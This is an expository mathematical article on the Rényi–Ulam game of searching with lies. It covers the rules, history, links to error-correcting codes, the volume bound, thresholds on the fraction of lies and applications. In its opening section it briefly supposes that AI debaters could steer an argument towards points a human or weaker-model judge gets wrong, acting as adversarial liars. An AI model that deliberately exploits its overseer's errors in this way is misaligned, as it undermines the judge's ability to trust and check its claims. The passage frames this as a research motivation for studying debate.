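# Searching with adversarial lies: the Rényi–Ulam game and what it suggests for debate judges

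## What is the Rényi–Ulam game?

The Rényi–Ulam game is a version of twenty questions in which some of the answers may be false. The Responder thinks of an object, and the Questioner has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The Responder may lie, but only within a limit the two agreed on beforehand. Mathematicians study how many questions the Questioner needs under each limit, and how much lying makes the task impossible. The game is named after the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam, who seem to have proposed it independently.

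In most uses of the theory, nobody lies on purpose; an instrument gives a wrong reading, or a patient's symptoms mislead a doctor. Pelc (2002) remarks in the survey *Searching games with errors* that practical examples of intentional lies are hard to find outside wartime, when an enemy tries to interfere with communications. AI debate may be another example. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who is a human or a weaker model. If the debaters can steer the argument towards points the judge gets wrong, the judge's errors will occur where they do the most harm, as an opponent's lies would.

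### The rules

The two players first agree on a search space of M objects, a number n of questions and a limit on lies. Each question has the form "is x in the set A?", where x is the unknown object and A is any subset of the search space. If the objects are numbers, the Questioner can ask "is it larger than 500?" or "is it 3, 17 or 204?". The Questioner wins by identifying x after the n questions. A winning strategy must succeed every time, whatever the Responder does within the limit. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) write that the Questioner must determine the object "with certainty".

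A "yes" to "is x in A?" counts against every object outside A, because the answer would be a lie if x were one of those objects. A "no" counts against every object inside A. For each object, the Questioner can therefore count the answers that must be lies if that object is x. An object remains a candidate as long as its count doesn't exceed the number of lies the rules allow. Gupta and Zhang (2024), in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*, picture these counts as coins on a number line, with one coin per object, all starting at zero. In each round, the Questioner splits the coins into two groups and an opponent picks the group that moves up one step. A coin that passes the limit on lies is out of the game.

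Suppose x is a number from 1 to 4 and the Responder may lie once. The Questioner asks whether x is in {1, 2}, then whether it is in {1, 3}, and hears yes both times. If x is 1, both answers were true. If x is 2 or 3, one was a lie. If x were 4, both would be lies, which the limit rules out. The Questioner now asks whether x is 1. If the answer is yes, x must be 1, because 2 or 3 would require a second lie. If the answer is no, x could still be 1, 2 or 3, but in each case the Responder has already lied once. The remaining answers must therefore be true, and two more questions are enough to identify x. Any other pair of opening answers leads to the same position with the numbers relabelled, so five questions are always enough, compared with two if the Responder is honest.

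Elwyn Berlekamp, an American coding theorist, later condensed this tally into a single number, the volume, which helps to tell who is winning.

### A Responder with nothing in mind

The Responder doesn't actually have to choose an object to win. *The Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* (Dumitriu and Spencer, 2002) describes a Responder who instead answers so that at least one object stays consistent with the limit on lies, and who wins if more than one is still consistent at the end.

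The Responder gains no extra power by not settling on an object in advance. Suppose that 2 and 3 are both still candidates after the last answer. The Responder could have chosen either one at the outset and legally given exactly these answers. Since the Questioner sees the same answers in both games, the Questioner has to name the same object in both, and is wrong in at least one. A strategy that must work with certainty therefore fails as soon as one such pair exists.

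In the four-number game above, an uncommitted Responder would answer no to "is it 1?" because a no leaves three candidates and a yes leaves one. At that point the no is not yet a lie or the truth. It becomes a lie if the last remaining candidate is 1, and the truth otherwise. An adversarial lie in this theory is a false answer that the Responder places wherever it harms the Questioner most, and not committing to an object gives the Responder the most flexibility in placing it. Because there is no chosen object to hide, both players have the same information. Both can see the whole tally, and for any given M, n and limit, one of them has a winning strategy.

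### Limits on lies

If the Responder could lie without limit, the answers would convey nothing. The simplest limit allows at most k lies in the whole game, however long it lasts. A proportional limit allows at most pn lies in a game of n questions, for some fixed fraction p. A stricter version, called prefix-bounded lies, applies the fraction at every point in the game, so at most pm of the first m answers may be false.

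The two proportional rules differ more than they may seem to, because only one lets the Responder use all its lies at the start. Suppose the game lasts twenty questions and p is one fifth. If only the total counts, the Responder has four lies and may spend them all on the first four answers, leaving the Questioner with no sign that those answers are false. With prefix-bounded lies, the first lie can come no earlier than the fifth answer and the second no earlier than the tenth, so most of the answers the Questioner has received are true at every point in the game.

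In the random-error version, as Pelc describes it, the Responder tosses a biased coin before each answer and lies if and only if it lands heads, which happens with a probability p below one half. The errors don't depend on the question or on anything earlier in the game. No strategy can guarantee a win, because a long run of false answers is always possible, though unlikely, so the Questioner aims to be right with high probability.

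The players must also agree on when the answers arrive. In an adaptive game the Questioner hears each answer before choosing the next question, as in the four-number example. In a batch game the Questioner submits all n questions at once, and the Responder can read the whole list before answering. The batch form is worse for the Questioner, but a hospital, for example, may prefer to run all its tests in parallel rather than wait for each result before ordering the next. Spencer and Winkler found that the fraction of lies a Questioner can tolerate is one half with prefix-bounded lies, one third when only the total counts, and one quarter in the batch game.

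Pelc lists further variations, including "half-lies", where only a "no" can be false, and games that restrict the form of the questions. The options on that list combine into 196 possible sets of rules, and researchers have not studied all of them.

### Origins

Rényi's version came first, in a Hungarian paper about finding faults, *Egy információelméleti problémáról* (Rényi, 1961). The paper begins with a mechanic looking for the one broken part in a complicated machine, such as a car engine or an electronic computer. The mechanic runs a subsystem, which should fail if it contains the broken part and work otherwise. But a loose contact or a bad meter can make the result wrong. Rényi saw the same structure in medical diagnosis, in the chemical analysis of an unknown substance, and in the work of an examining magistrate whose witnesses are not all reliable. His last example is Bar-Kochba,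 the Hungarian parlour game of guessing what someone has in mind from yes-or-no answers. Rényi noted that real players get some answers wrong because they misunderstand the question or do not know the facts.

The mathematics in that paper concerns random errors. Each answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, independently of the others. The questions are also random, with every subset of the search space equally likely to come up. Rényi justified the random questions by observing that a different mechanic would have tested different subsystems. The Questioner chooses the object that agrees with the most answers. Rényi worked out how many questions this takes to find the object with any required probability below 1, and showed that for a large search space the number grows in proportion to the logarithm of M.

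Rényi mentioned a game with deliberate lies in a parenthesis in 1961, although Pelc dates his version to a later publication, of 1976, in which the answering player "is allowed to lie a certain number of times". The 1961 version is a variant of Bar-Kochba in which the answering player may give intentionally false answers, provided that they never exceed, for instance, a fifth of the questions asked so far. Rényi did not analyse this variant, and only remarked in a footnote that it does not quite fit the random model but is not too far from it. Spencer and Winkler found the threshold for this kind of prefix-bounded limit some thirty years later.

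Ulam's version also appeared in 1976, in his autobiography *Adventures of a Mathematician*. Someone thinks of a number between one and one million. If every answer is true, twenty questions suffice, because each question can halve the remaining range and a million is just under 2^20. Ulam asked how many it would take if the other person could "lie once or twice". This is harder, he pointed out, because the Questioner does not know when the lie was told. Pelc later proved that 25 questions are needed for one lie.

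For years, researchers credited Ulam alone. Papers from the late 1980s and the 1990s used the names "Ulam's game" and "Ulam's problem", and most did not cite Rényi. Language must have been a large part of the reason. The 1961 paper is in Hungarian, and Rényi's *On a Problem of Information Theory* (1961), which followed it in the same journal under an English title, is only two pages long. The 1976 text was also in Hungarian, and no English translation appeared until 1984. Ulam's puzzle, by contrast, was in English and took one paragraph to state. In the survey, Pelc acknowledges that several of his own papers overlooked Rényi, and he credits Ferdinando Cicalese and Ugo Vaccaro with noticing the earlier work and proposing the joint name.

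### The same problem as a noisy channel

Engineers had arrived at the same mathematics by studying communication. For example, a spacecraft might need to send one of M possible messages to Earth. Its transmitter is weak, so noise may flip some of the bits on the way. The ground station's transmitter is powerful, so its signals arrive intact and, in the idealised model, without delay. Coding theorists call this a noisy channel with noiseless feedback.

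The message is the unknown object, and the ground station is the Questioner. The station sends up a question about the message, and the craft replies with a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. The craft always sends the correct answer, so a lie is a bit that flips on the way down. The Responder represents the craft and the noise together. Both ends know the questioning strategy in advance, so the station does not need to transmit its questions. It can send back each bit it receives, which lets the craft determine the next question. A strategy that finds any of M objects in n questions despite k lies is thus also a code that delivers any of M messages in n bits despite k flips, and every such code is also a strategy. Gupta and Zhang note that their results on codes carry over directly to search with lies.

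Berlekamp studied this channel in his 1964 doctoral thesis, twelve years before Ulam's book. According to the thesis abstract, reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, information theorists already knew that feedback does not raise the capacity of such a channel, and it was unclear whether feedback was useful at all. Berlekamp showed that feedback can make errors substantially less likely at low transmission rates. The abstract also suggests using Berlekamp's strategies to design series of experiments in which each experiment depends on earlier results, which is close to what Rényi's mechanic was doing.

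Without feedback, the adaptive game becomes the batch game, in which the Questioner writes down all n questions before receiving any answers. This is the problem of ordinary error-correcting codes, whose theory Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming founded around 1950. Each object has a codeword, the string of n truthful answers for that object. With at most k lies, the string the Questioner receives differs from the true codeword in at most k places. If every two codewords differ in at least 2k + 1 places, only one can be that close, and the Questioner picks it. If some pair differs in 2k places or fewer, the Responder can give a string within k places of both, and the Questioner cannot tell which object is meant. Pelc thinks this version hardly counts as a game because it has only three moves: all the questions, all the answers, and the verdict.

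### Two candidates and k lies

The smallest nontrivial case has two candidates, a and b, and a Responder who may lie up to k times. Identifying the right candidate takes exactly 2k + 1 questions.

2k + 1 questions are enough because the Questioner can ask "is it a?" that many times and go with the majority. At most k of the answers are false, so at least k + 1 are true. The Questioner therefore needs three questions if one lie is allowed and five if two are. Dumitriu and Spencer use this as a step in larger games, where asking a question 2k + 1 times guarantees that the majority answer is correct.

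2k questions are too few because the Responder can keep both a and b as candidates. A question is useful only if it separates a from b, and any answer to such a question counts against exactly one of them. The Responder points to a in the first k of these answers and to b in the rest, so neither object has more than k lies against it. The batch game has the same length, because only one question is worth asking and the Questioner gains nothing by waiting for the answers. In coding terms, the strategy is the repetition code, which for one lie sends 000 or 111.

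With two candidates, the Questioner is certain to win even if 10 of 21 answers, nearly half, are lies. Adding a third candidate lowers the share of lies the Questioner can tolerate if the only limit is on the total number of lies. The majority vote also depends on being able to repeat a question and perhaps get a different answer. Pelc considered a game that forbids repetition, to model a permanently broken test that gives the same wrong result each time. In that game, the Questioner can't tell two candidates apart if even one lie is possible.

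## How many extra questions does a fixed number of lies cost?

Any number up to one million can be written with twenty binary digits, so a Questioner who hears only true answers can find it by asking for each digit. If the Responder may lie once, the Questioner could ask for each digit three times and go with the majority, which takes 60 questions. Asking for each digit twice takes fewer. If the two answers agree, both must be true, since otherwise both would be lies. If they disagree, the Responder has used up the lie, and a third answer settles the digit. This can happen only once, so 41 questions are always enough.

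Both methods protect all twenty digits against a lie, although at most one answer is false. The Questioner needs far fewer questions if it asks for each digit once and looks for the lie afterwards. The twenty answers spell out a number, and the unknown number either equals it or differs from it in a single digit. That leaves 21 candidates out of a million. Picking one object out of 21 takes five questions when all answers are true, and five are enough here too, even though one of those answers may be the lie, so the total is 25.

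To prove that no method can succeed with only 24 questions, we use Berlekamp's volume, which measures how far the Questioner still has to go.

### The state of the game and its volume

If the Responder may lie k times, a list of k + 1 numbers describes any position completely, because all that matters about each object is how many lies it would imply. Pelc writes this state as (x₀, x₁, …, xₖ), where x₀ is the number of candidates that agree with every answer so far, x₁ the number that imply exactly one lie, and so on up to k. The game starts at (M, 0, …, 0). As with the coins on the number line, each answer moves the candidates it counts against one place to the right, or eliminates them if they are already in the last place. In the four-number game with one lie, the state went from (4, 0) to (2, 2) and then to (1, 2).

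A candidate that agrees with every answer is harder to get rid of than one that has already used up all the lies, so the volume gives it more weight. Suppose j questions remain and a candidate has r lies to spare. If it is the right one, the Responder can still lie in up to r of the j answers. Writing C(j, i) for the number of ways to choose i things out of j, there are

C(j, 0) + C(j, 1) + … + C(j, r)

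ways to do this, each producing a different sequence of answers. The volume of a state is the sum of these numbers over all candidates. With one lie the formula is short. A candidate that agrees with everything counts j + 1, because the Responder may tell no further lie or put one in any of j places. A candidate that already implies a lie counts 1. The state (a, b) with j questions left thus has volume a(j + 1) + b.

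Whatever the Questioner asks, the volumes of the two possible next states add up to the volume of the present state. Pelc calls this the volume conservation law. For a candidate with r lies to spare, one of the two possible answers would be true, leaving r lies for the remaining j − 1 answers, and the other would be a lie, leaving r − 1. Every way of placing the lies falls under exactly one of these cases, so the candidate's weights in the two new states add up to its present weight. Summing over all candidates gives the law.

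The Responder can exploit this by always giving the answer that leaves the larger volume, which is at least half of the current one. If the volume exceeds 2^n with n questions to go, it then exceeds 2^(n−1) after the first answer, 2^(n−2) after the second, and 1 after the last. At that point every candidate counts exactly 1, so at least two are left and the Questioner has lost. A Questioner who is sure to win in n questions must therefore have started with a volume of at most 2^n:

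M × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] ≤ 2^n.

This inequality is the volume bound. Hamming had found it for ordinary error-correcting codes, and therefore for the batch game. Berlekamp's version is stronger because it also covers the adaptive game.

In another proof, which Spencer (2003) lists as "random play" in the lecture slides *LIAR!*, the Responder doesn't need to calculate anything and tosses a fair coin for each answer. For any one candidate, each answer is then a lie with probability one half, so the chance that the candidate survives all n answers is the sum in the square brackets divided by 2^n. Multiplying by M gives the average number of survivors. If that average is above 1, some sequence of tosses must leave at least two candidates, so the Questioner's strategy can't be certain to work. This is true of every strategy the Questioner could use, and one of the two players must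 have a winning strategy, so the Responder has one.

For four numbers and one lie, the volume at the start of a four-question game is 4 × 5 = 20, which is more than 2⁴ = 16. Four questions are not enough, so the five-question strategy is the best possible.

### Ulam's million

With one million numbers, one lie and 24 questions, the starting volume is 1,000,000 × 25 = 25,000,000. This exceeds 2^24 = 16,777,216, so the Responder wins. With 25 questions, the volume is 26,000,000, which is less than 2^25 = 33,554,432. The volume bound no longer rules out a win for the Questioner, but it doesn't guarantee one, because the Questioner may be unable to split the volume evenly enough at every step. Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough, and *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

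They first enlarge the search space to 2^20 = 1,048,576 numbers, which can only make the task harder, and ask for the twenty binary digits. Each of these questions splits every group of candidates exactly in half, so it halves the volume. The state afterwards is always (1, 20), meaning that one number agrees with all the answers and twenty numbers differ from it in one digit. Five questions remain, and the volume is 6 + 20 = 26, below the 32 that five questions can handle.

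Osthus and Watkinson call the twenty candidates that already imply a lie "pennies", because each adds exactly 1 to the volume. They then add six imaginary pennies, which again makes the task no easier, so that the state becomes (1, 26) and the volume exactly 32. The Questioner can now halve the volume with every question. The first asks whether x is in a set containing eleven pennies and the candidate that agrees with every answer so far.

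If the answer is no, those eleven pennies drop out, the candidate that agreed with everything becomes a penny itself, and it joins the fifteen pennies outside the set. The Responder has no lie left in any of these sixteen cases, so the Questioner can find x by ordinary halving in the four remaining questions. If the answer is yes, the pennies outside the set drop out and the state is (1, 11), with volume 5 + 11 = 16. The Questioner repeats the manoeuvre with smaller sets:

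| Questions left | State | Set in the question | State after "no" | State after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 26) | the agreeing candidate and 11 pennies | (0, 16) | (1, 11) |
| 4 | (1, 11) | the agreeing candidate and 4 pennies | (0, 8) | (1, 4) |
| 3 | (1, 4) | the agreeing candidate and 1 penny | (0, 4) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | the agreeing candidate alone | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |

A "no" at any stage leaves exactly as many pennies as the remaining questions can tell apart. Four "yes" answers in a row identify x with one question left over.

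For this search, the Questioner gains nothing from hearing the answers one at a time. *Ulam's Game and Error Correcting Codes* (Krieger, 2012) presents a solution by Ivan Niven that uses 25 questions in a single batch. Twenty ask for the binary digits, and the other five are checks that ask whether the number of ones in a chosen set of digits is odd. The answers are numbered 1 to 25, with the checks at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each check covers the answers whose position number has a 1 in a particular place when written in binary. A false answer at position 13, which is 8 + 4 + 1, makes only the checks at 8, 4 and 1 fail, so adding the positions of the failed checks gives the position of the lie. If no check fails, there was no lie. This is a Hamming code, and it works because five checks have 32 possible outcomes, enough to distinguish the 25 possible positions of a lie and the case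 where there is none.

The smallest search space for which a single batch is worse than adaptive questioning has 21 objects. According to Pelc, the Questioner needs eight questions in the adaptive game and nine in the batch game.

### When the Questioner can reach the bound

Pelc's theorem for one lie gives the exact number of questions for a search space of any size. If M is even, it is the smallest n for which M(n + 1) ≤ 2^n, just as in the volume bound. If M is odd, it is the smallest n for which

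M(n + 1) + (n − 1) ≤ 2^n.

The extra n − 1 comes from the first question, which can't split an odd number of objects in half. With five objects and five questions, the volume is 5 × 6 = 30, which is below the limit of 32. But the Questioner has to put at least three objects on one side, and if the Responder picks that side, the state is (3, 2) with four questions left. The volume is then 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, which is above the new limit of 16, so the Responder wins and five objects take six questions.

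Uneven splits are also the main difficulty with more lies. A candidate with several lies to spare weighs so much that a difference of one between the two sides can push one of the volumes over the limit. The Questioner has to balance the sides with lighter candidates, if there are enough of them. In an example from Spencer with one lie and ten questions left, the state is (17, 837), meaning that 17 candidates have a lie to spare and 837 "pennies" have none. The volume is 17 × 11 + 837 = 1,024, exactly 2^10. The Questioner can't halve 17, but can ask about eight of the heavy candidates and 423 of the pennies. A yes leads to (8, 432) and a no to (9, 422), both with volume 512.

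At the start of a game there are no pennies to balance with, because a candidate can't have k lies against it until k questions have been asked. Spencer proved that for any fixed number k of lies and all sufficiently large n, the Questioner wins the n-question game if and only if they can play the first k questions so that the remaining volume is at most 2^(n−k), whatever the answers. After those questions, there are enough pennies to even out the later splits. The largest search space the Questioner can handle in n questions is therefore close to 2^n / C(n, k), and the ratio between the two tends to 1 as n grows.

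If M is a large enough power of two, the Questioner can halve the state exactly in each of the first k questions, so for any fixed k, the volume bound gives the exact answer for all but finitely many powers of two. As Pelc recounts, the only exception with two lies is four objects, where the bound is seven questions but the Questioner needs eight. With three lies, the exceptions are 4, 8 and 32 objects. The batch game is less well understood, and for two lies the shortest codes are still unknown for many powers of two. Splitting the questions into two batches helps a great deal. For any fixed number of lies and a large enough power of two, the Questioner then needs no more questions than in the adaptive game, asking for all the binary digits in the first batch and everything else in the second.

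For two lies, the other case in Ulam's puzzle, the answer is 29 questions, which Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc found soon after the solution for one lie. Two pairs of researchers independently found 33 for three lies. Hill, Karim and Berlekamp (1998), in *The solution of a problem of Ulam on searching with lies*, settled the problem for 2^20 numbers and every possible limit on lies, 34 years after Berlekamp's thesis. For exactly one million numbers, Pelc's survey gives the following values:

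| Lies the Responder may tell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 25 | 29 | 33 | 36 | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 53 |

The first lie adds five questions. For k lies, where k is at least nine, the number of questions needed is 3k + 26, so each lie after the ninth adds exactly three.

### Why each further lie costs three questions

The volume bound can't explain why each extra lie eventually requires three more questions. For a million objects, it gives the right answer up to eleven lies, but with twelve lies it gives 61 questions and the Questioner needs 62. The gap then widens, and with 100 lies the bound is about 280 questions while the true number is 326. In terms of Spencer's coin tosses, the bound requires only that a fair coin tossed n times has at most a one-in-M chance of landing heads k times or fewer. When k is large,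 this holds once n is somewhat above 2k, so by volume alone each extra lie would eventually require little more than two questions.

The third question comes from positions with three candidates, a, b and c. Any useful question separates one of them from the other two, and the Responder can always choose the answer that counts only against the one. Eventually one candidate, say a, has k + 1 lies against it and drops out. The Responder can then keep both b and c in the game until each has exactly k lies against it. The Questioner has now asked (k + 1) + k + k = 3k + 1 questions and still has two candidates, so needs one more, for a total of 3k + 2. That total is always enough, because every useful answer counts against at least one remaining candidate, and the three can have at most 3k + 1 lies against them while two survive.

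For three objects, then, each additional lie adds exactly three questions. The same argument explains the exception with four objects and two lies. Four objects require at least as many questions as three, and three objects with two lies already take 3 × 2 + 2 = 8.

A larger search space doesn't increase the number of questions each lie adds. While many candidates remain, the Questioner can put about half on each side, so every answer counts against about half of them. With three candidates, the Responder can limit this to a third. Berlekamp proved that for any fixed search space of at least three objects, the number of questions divided by the number of lies, k, tends to 3 as k grows. With nine or more lies, finding one object among a million takes only 24 more questions than finding one among three. For a million objects, the share of lies, k out of 3k + 26 answers, approaches one third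 but never reaches it, which fits the threshold Spencer and Winkler found for games that limit only the total number of lies.

### The cost of locating the lies

With few lies and a large search space, the price of a lie depends on the size of the space. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, showed that the Questioner needs

log M + k log log M + O(k log k)

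questions, where the logarithms are to base 2 and the last term stands for something that grows at most in proportion to k log k. The first term is the cost of the search without lies. For a million objects it is 19.9, and log log M is 4.3. If one ignores the last term and rounds up, the formula happens to give 25, 29 and 33 for one, two and three lies, which are the exact values. For four lies it gives 38 instead of 36.

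The middle term counts the extra questions needed to find out where the lies were. By the end of the game the Questioner knows the object, and therefore also knows which answers were false, so the answers must contain enough information to determine both. Identifying one false answer among about log M answers takes about log log M yes-or-no answers, and identifying k of them takes about k times as many. In the million-number game, this term accounts for the increase from 20 questions to 25, because the Questioner has to work out which of the twenty digits, if any, is wrong.

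The logarithm of a logarithm grows very slowly. If the search space had 2^1000 objects, the Questioner would need 1,000 questions without lies and 1,010 with one lie. Asking each question three times would take 3,000.

Rivest and colleagues also proved that the Questioner can achieve this with comparison questions alone, of the form "is x at most c?". These questions don't let the Questioner choose an arbitrary mixture of heavy and light candidates for each set, but the proof shows that an even split is still possible by replacing the list of objects with a continuous line from 0 to 1. As the cut-off c moves along the line, the volumes that would follow a "yes" and a "no" both change smoothly. The "yes" volume is no larger than the "no" volume when c is 0 and no smaller when c is 1, so the two are equal at some cut-off. This avoids the uneven splits that make whole objects difficult to handle.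 The possible values of x may still end up in several separate stretches of the line, but k further comparisons are enough to reduce them to one. The restriction to comparisons therefore adds at most about k questions. It adds none in Ulam's original problem, with a million possibilities and one lie, since Aigner and Innes later showed independently that 25 comparisons suffice.

The formula overestimates the number of questions needed when there are many lies. With a million objects and 1,000 lies, k log k alone is nearly 10,000, but the Questioner needs only 3,026 unrestricted questions. *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* (Long, 1992) reanalysed the comparison strategy of Rivest and colleagues and showed that the number of questions never exceeds a constant multiple of log M + k. No strategy can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Long's result is consistent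 with the original formula because the two describe different ranges. Each lie adds about log log M questions when lies are few, and a constant number when they are many.

#### Objects that are not equally likely

In practice some objects are more probable than others. A mechanic knows which parts fail most often and can try those first. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, studied a game in which both players know the probability μ(x) of each object and the Questioner tries to keep the average number of questions low, while still finding the object with certainty. Without lies, the best average lies between H(μ) and H(μ) + 1, where H(μ) is Shannon's entropy, the average of log(1/μ(x)). With up to k lies it is roughly

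H(μ) + k·H₂(μ),

where H₂(μ) is the average of log log(1/μ(x)). If all M objects are equally likely, μ(x) is 1/M and this becomes log M + k log log M, as before.

The explanation for equally likely objects also applies here, to each object separately. An object with probability μ(x) takes about log(1/μ(x)) questions to find, and each lie could be any one of about that many answers. A more probable object therefore takes fewer questions to find and fewer extra questions per lie, because a shorter search has fewer places for a lie. Suppose half the probability is spread evenly over 128 common faults and the other half over 32,768 rare ones. A common fault then has probability 2^−8 and a rare one 2^−16. The two leading terms come to 12 + 3.5k, compared with about 15 + 3.9k if all the faults were equally likely.

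To prove that no strategy can do much better, Dagan and colleagues let the Responder place the lies at random. The record of the game determines both the object and the positions of the lies, so the average number of answers can't be smaller than the information in the two together. Their strategy for the Questioner is a binary search that looks for signs of a lie in the answers that follow it. Suppose x is below 50 and the Responder says that it is above. All the later questions in the search then ask about cut-offs above 50, and the true answer to every one of them is "below". A long run of identical answers is unlikely in an honest search, where each direction comes up about half the time. After d questions, the Questioner suspects an answer if about log d answers in a row after it all point the opposite way. The Questioner then asks that question again, and accepts an answer for good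 once the Responder has given it k + 1 times. Each lie wastes about log d questions, which gives the double logarithm in the formula because d is roughly log(1/μ(x)).

The strategy also works if the Questioner's assumed probabilities are somewhat wrong. The average number of questions then rises by roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an assumed distribution is from the true one. If the Responder tells fewer lies than the rules permit, the Questioner needs the double logarithm of extra questions only for the lies told. Dagan and colleagues point out that the strategy of Rivest and colleagues lacks this advantage.

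#### Setting a price with false sales data

*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to a seller who doesn't know how much buyers are willing to pay. The seller names a price in each of T rounds, and every buyer has the same hidden valuation between 0 and 1. Buyers accept any price up to that valuation, so each round answers a comparison question, but in up to C rounds an adversary can make a sale look like a refusal or the reverse. The seller wants to keep regret low, where regret is the revenue lost compared with charging exactly the valuation every round.

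If the seller knows C, they can find the valuation with the method of Rivest and colleagues, using T price intervals of length 1/T as the objects of the search. Once the search has found the interval that contains the valuation, the seller charges its lower end for the rest of the game and loses at most 1/T per round, or at most 1 in total. Nearly all the regret therefore comes from the search, where the seller loses at most 1 per question. Kalupahana and colleagues show that the search takes at most a constant multiple of C + log T questions, the same kind of bound as Long's. The best earlier guarantee for known C was a multiple of C log log T, so when there are many false reports, the regret per false report no longer grows with the length of the game.

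This use of the theory depends on knowing the limit on lies in advance, as the Questioner does in the Rényi–Ulam game, but a seller usually doesn't know it. For that case, Kalupahana and colleagues designed a different search, which keeps testing both ends of the current interval and goes back a step whenever an answer contradicts an earlier one. With high probability, its regret is at most a constant multiple of C + (log T)², even though the seller never learns C.

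## What fraction of lies can the questioner survive?

When the players fix the number of lies in advance, the Questioner can always win by asking more questions. If the rules instead let the Responder lie in a fixed fraction p of the answers, a longer game also gives the Responder more lies, so extra questions may not help.

Spencer and Winkler proved that this game has a threshold under each of three sets of rules. Below the threshold, the Questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log M. Above it, the Questioner can't win at all once the search space is large enough, however long the game lasts. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, also list what happens exactly at each threshold:

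| Rules | Threshold | Questions needed below it | Exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive game, prefix-bounded lies | 1/2 | proportional to log M | the Responder wins if M is at least 3 |
| Adaptive game, only the total counts | 1/3 | proportional to log M | the Responder wins if M is at least 5 |
| Batch game, only the total counts | 1/4 | proportional to log M | the Questioner wins, but needs a number of questions proportional to M |

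Other researchers had found parts of the theorem earlier. Berlekamp (1964), in *Block coding with noiseless feedback*, established the one-third limit for noisy channels, where it applies to the fraction of flipped bits. Pelc found the one-quarter threshold for the batch game, also as a result about codes, and Spencer and Winkler later rediscovered it. According to Dhagat and colleagues, Lajos Pósa also obtained some of the results but did not publish them.

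### Why one third is out of reach

In the adaptive game where only the total number of lies is limited, the Responder can hold out for a long time if three candidates have no lies against them. As the previous section showed, a Responder with k lies can last until the Questioner has asked 3k + 2 questions, because there is always an answer that counts against at most one of the three. If k is more than a third of n, then 3k is more than n, so the Questioner can run out of questions before identifying the right candidate.

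When the Responder may lie in exactly one third of the answers, the outcome for three candidates depends on rounding. In a game of n questions, the Responder may tell k lies, where k is n/3 rounded down, so n is 3k, 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The Questioner can guarantee a win with 3k + 2 questions but not with fewer. For example, a game of five questions allows one lie, and we have already seen that five questions are enough to find one number out of four despite one lie, so they are also enough for three.

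With five objects, the rounding no longer helps the Questioner. The first question puts at least three objects on one side, and the Responder gives the answer that favours that side. At least three candidates then have no lies against them, and n − 1 questions remain. Since n is at most 3k + 2, the Questioner has at least one question fewer than needed. More objects can only help the Responder, so at a lie fraction of one third the Questioner loses every game with five or more.

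This Responder has not settled on an object, whereas the sender on a noisy channel has a definite message. An adversary who flips the sender's bits must stay within the limit for that message. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) gives a proof for this setting. For three possible messages a, b and c, the adversary works out which bit the sender would transmit for each and makes the receiver see the majority bit. The receiver therefore sees the same sequence whichever message is the real one. The adversary keeps count of the flips each message would have required.

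Suppose c is the first message whose count exceeds n/3, and the count for b later reaches n/3 while the count for a is no higher. From then on, the adversary makes every bit match what would be sent for b. If the message is b, this takes no further flips. If it is a, the adversary may have to flip every remaining bit. But each earlier bit added to at most one of the three counts, so the counts for b and c add up to about 2n/3. The flips already made for a plus all the remaining bits therefore total at most about n/3. The receiver gets the same string for a and b, so it cannot tell them apart.

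Gupta and colleagues allow the adversary one flip more than n/3 in this proof. The adversary needs the extra flip only if n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which is the case where the Questioner can find one object out of three.

### Discarding contradictory answers

If the Responder lies in fewer than a third of the answers, the Questioner can win by looking for contradictions. When three answers can't all be true, at least one is a lie, so discarding all three removes a lie and at most two true answers. At that rate of lying, the Questioner can do this for every lie and still have answers left over.

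Dhagat and colleagues turned this idea into a strategy. Suppose the objects are the numbers from 0 to M − 1, where M is a power of two. The Questioner keeps a list of trusted "yes" answers, each of which places x in one half of the previous interval. To extend the list, the Questioner asks whether x is in the left half of the current interval and, if the answer is "no", whether it is in the right half. A "yes" to either question joins the list. If both answers are "no", they contradict the trusted answer that placed x in the current interval, so the Questioner discards all three and goes back to the previous interval.

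In the following game, x is 5 and the numbers run from 0 to 7:

| Question | Answer | What the Questioner does |
|---|---|---|
| Is x in 0–3? | no | keeps the answer and asks about the other half |
| Is x in 4–7? | yes | trusts the answer |
| Is x in 4–5? | no (a lie) | keeps the answer and asks about the other half |
| Is x in 6–7? | no | finds a contradiction and discards the last three answers |
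| Is x in 4–7? | yes | trusts the answer |
| Is x in 4–5? | yes | trusts the answer |
| Is x equal to 4? | no | keeps the answer and asks about the other half |
| Is x equal to 5? | yes | trusts the answer |

Once the interval contains a single number, the Questioner keeps asking about that number until the game ends and adds each "yes" to the list. Each "no" contradicts the latest "yes", so the Questioner discards both.

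After the contradiction in the example, the Questioner keeps the "no" about 0–3, which was not part of the contradiction, and so doesn't ask about 0–3 again. In the strategy as Dhagat and colleagues wrote it, the Questioner discards this "no" too. One lie then wastes four answers, and a Responder who lies once in every four answers can keep sending the Questioner back to the start for the whole game. If the Questioner keeps the "no", the strategy works with the number of questions that Dhagat and colleagues give.

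To see how many questions it takes, suppose that at the end the list contains t trusted answers and the Questioner has discarded d groups. Each trusted "yes" comes with at most one "no" about the other half, and one further "no" may still be waiting for its partner. Each discarded group has at most three answers, so

n ≤ 2t + 1 + 3d.

Each group also contains at least one lie, so d is at most pn, and 2t + 1 is at least (1 − 3p)n. Narrowing the search space down to a single number takes log M trusted answers. The Questioner is therefore sure to get that far if the number of questions is at least

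(2 log M + 1)/(1 − 3p).

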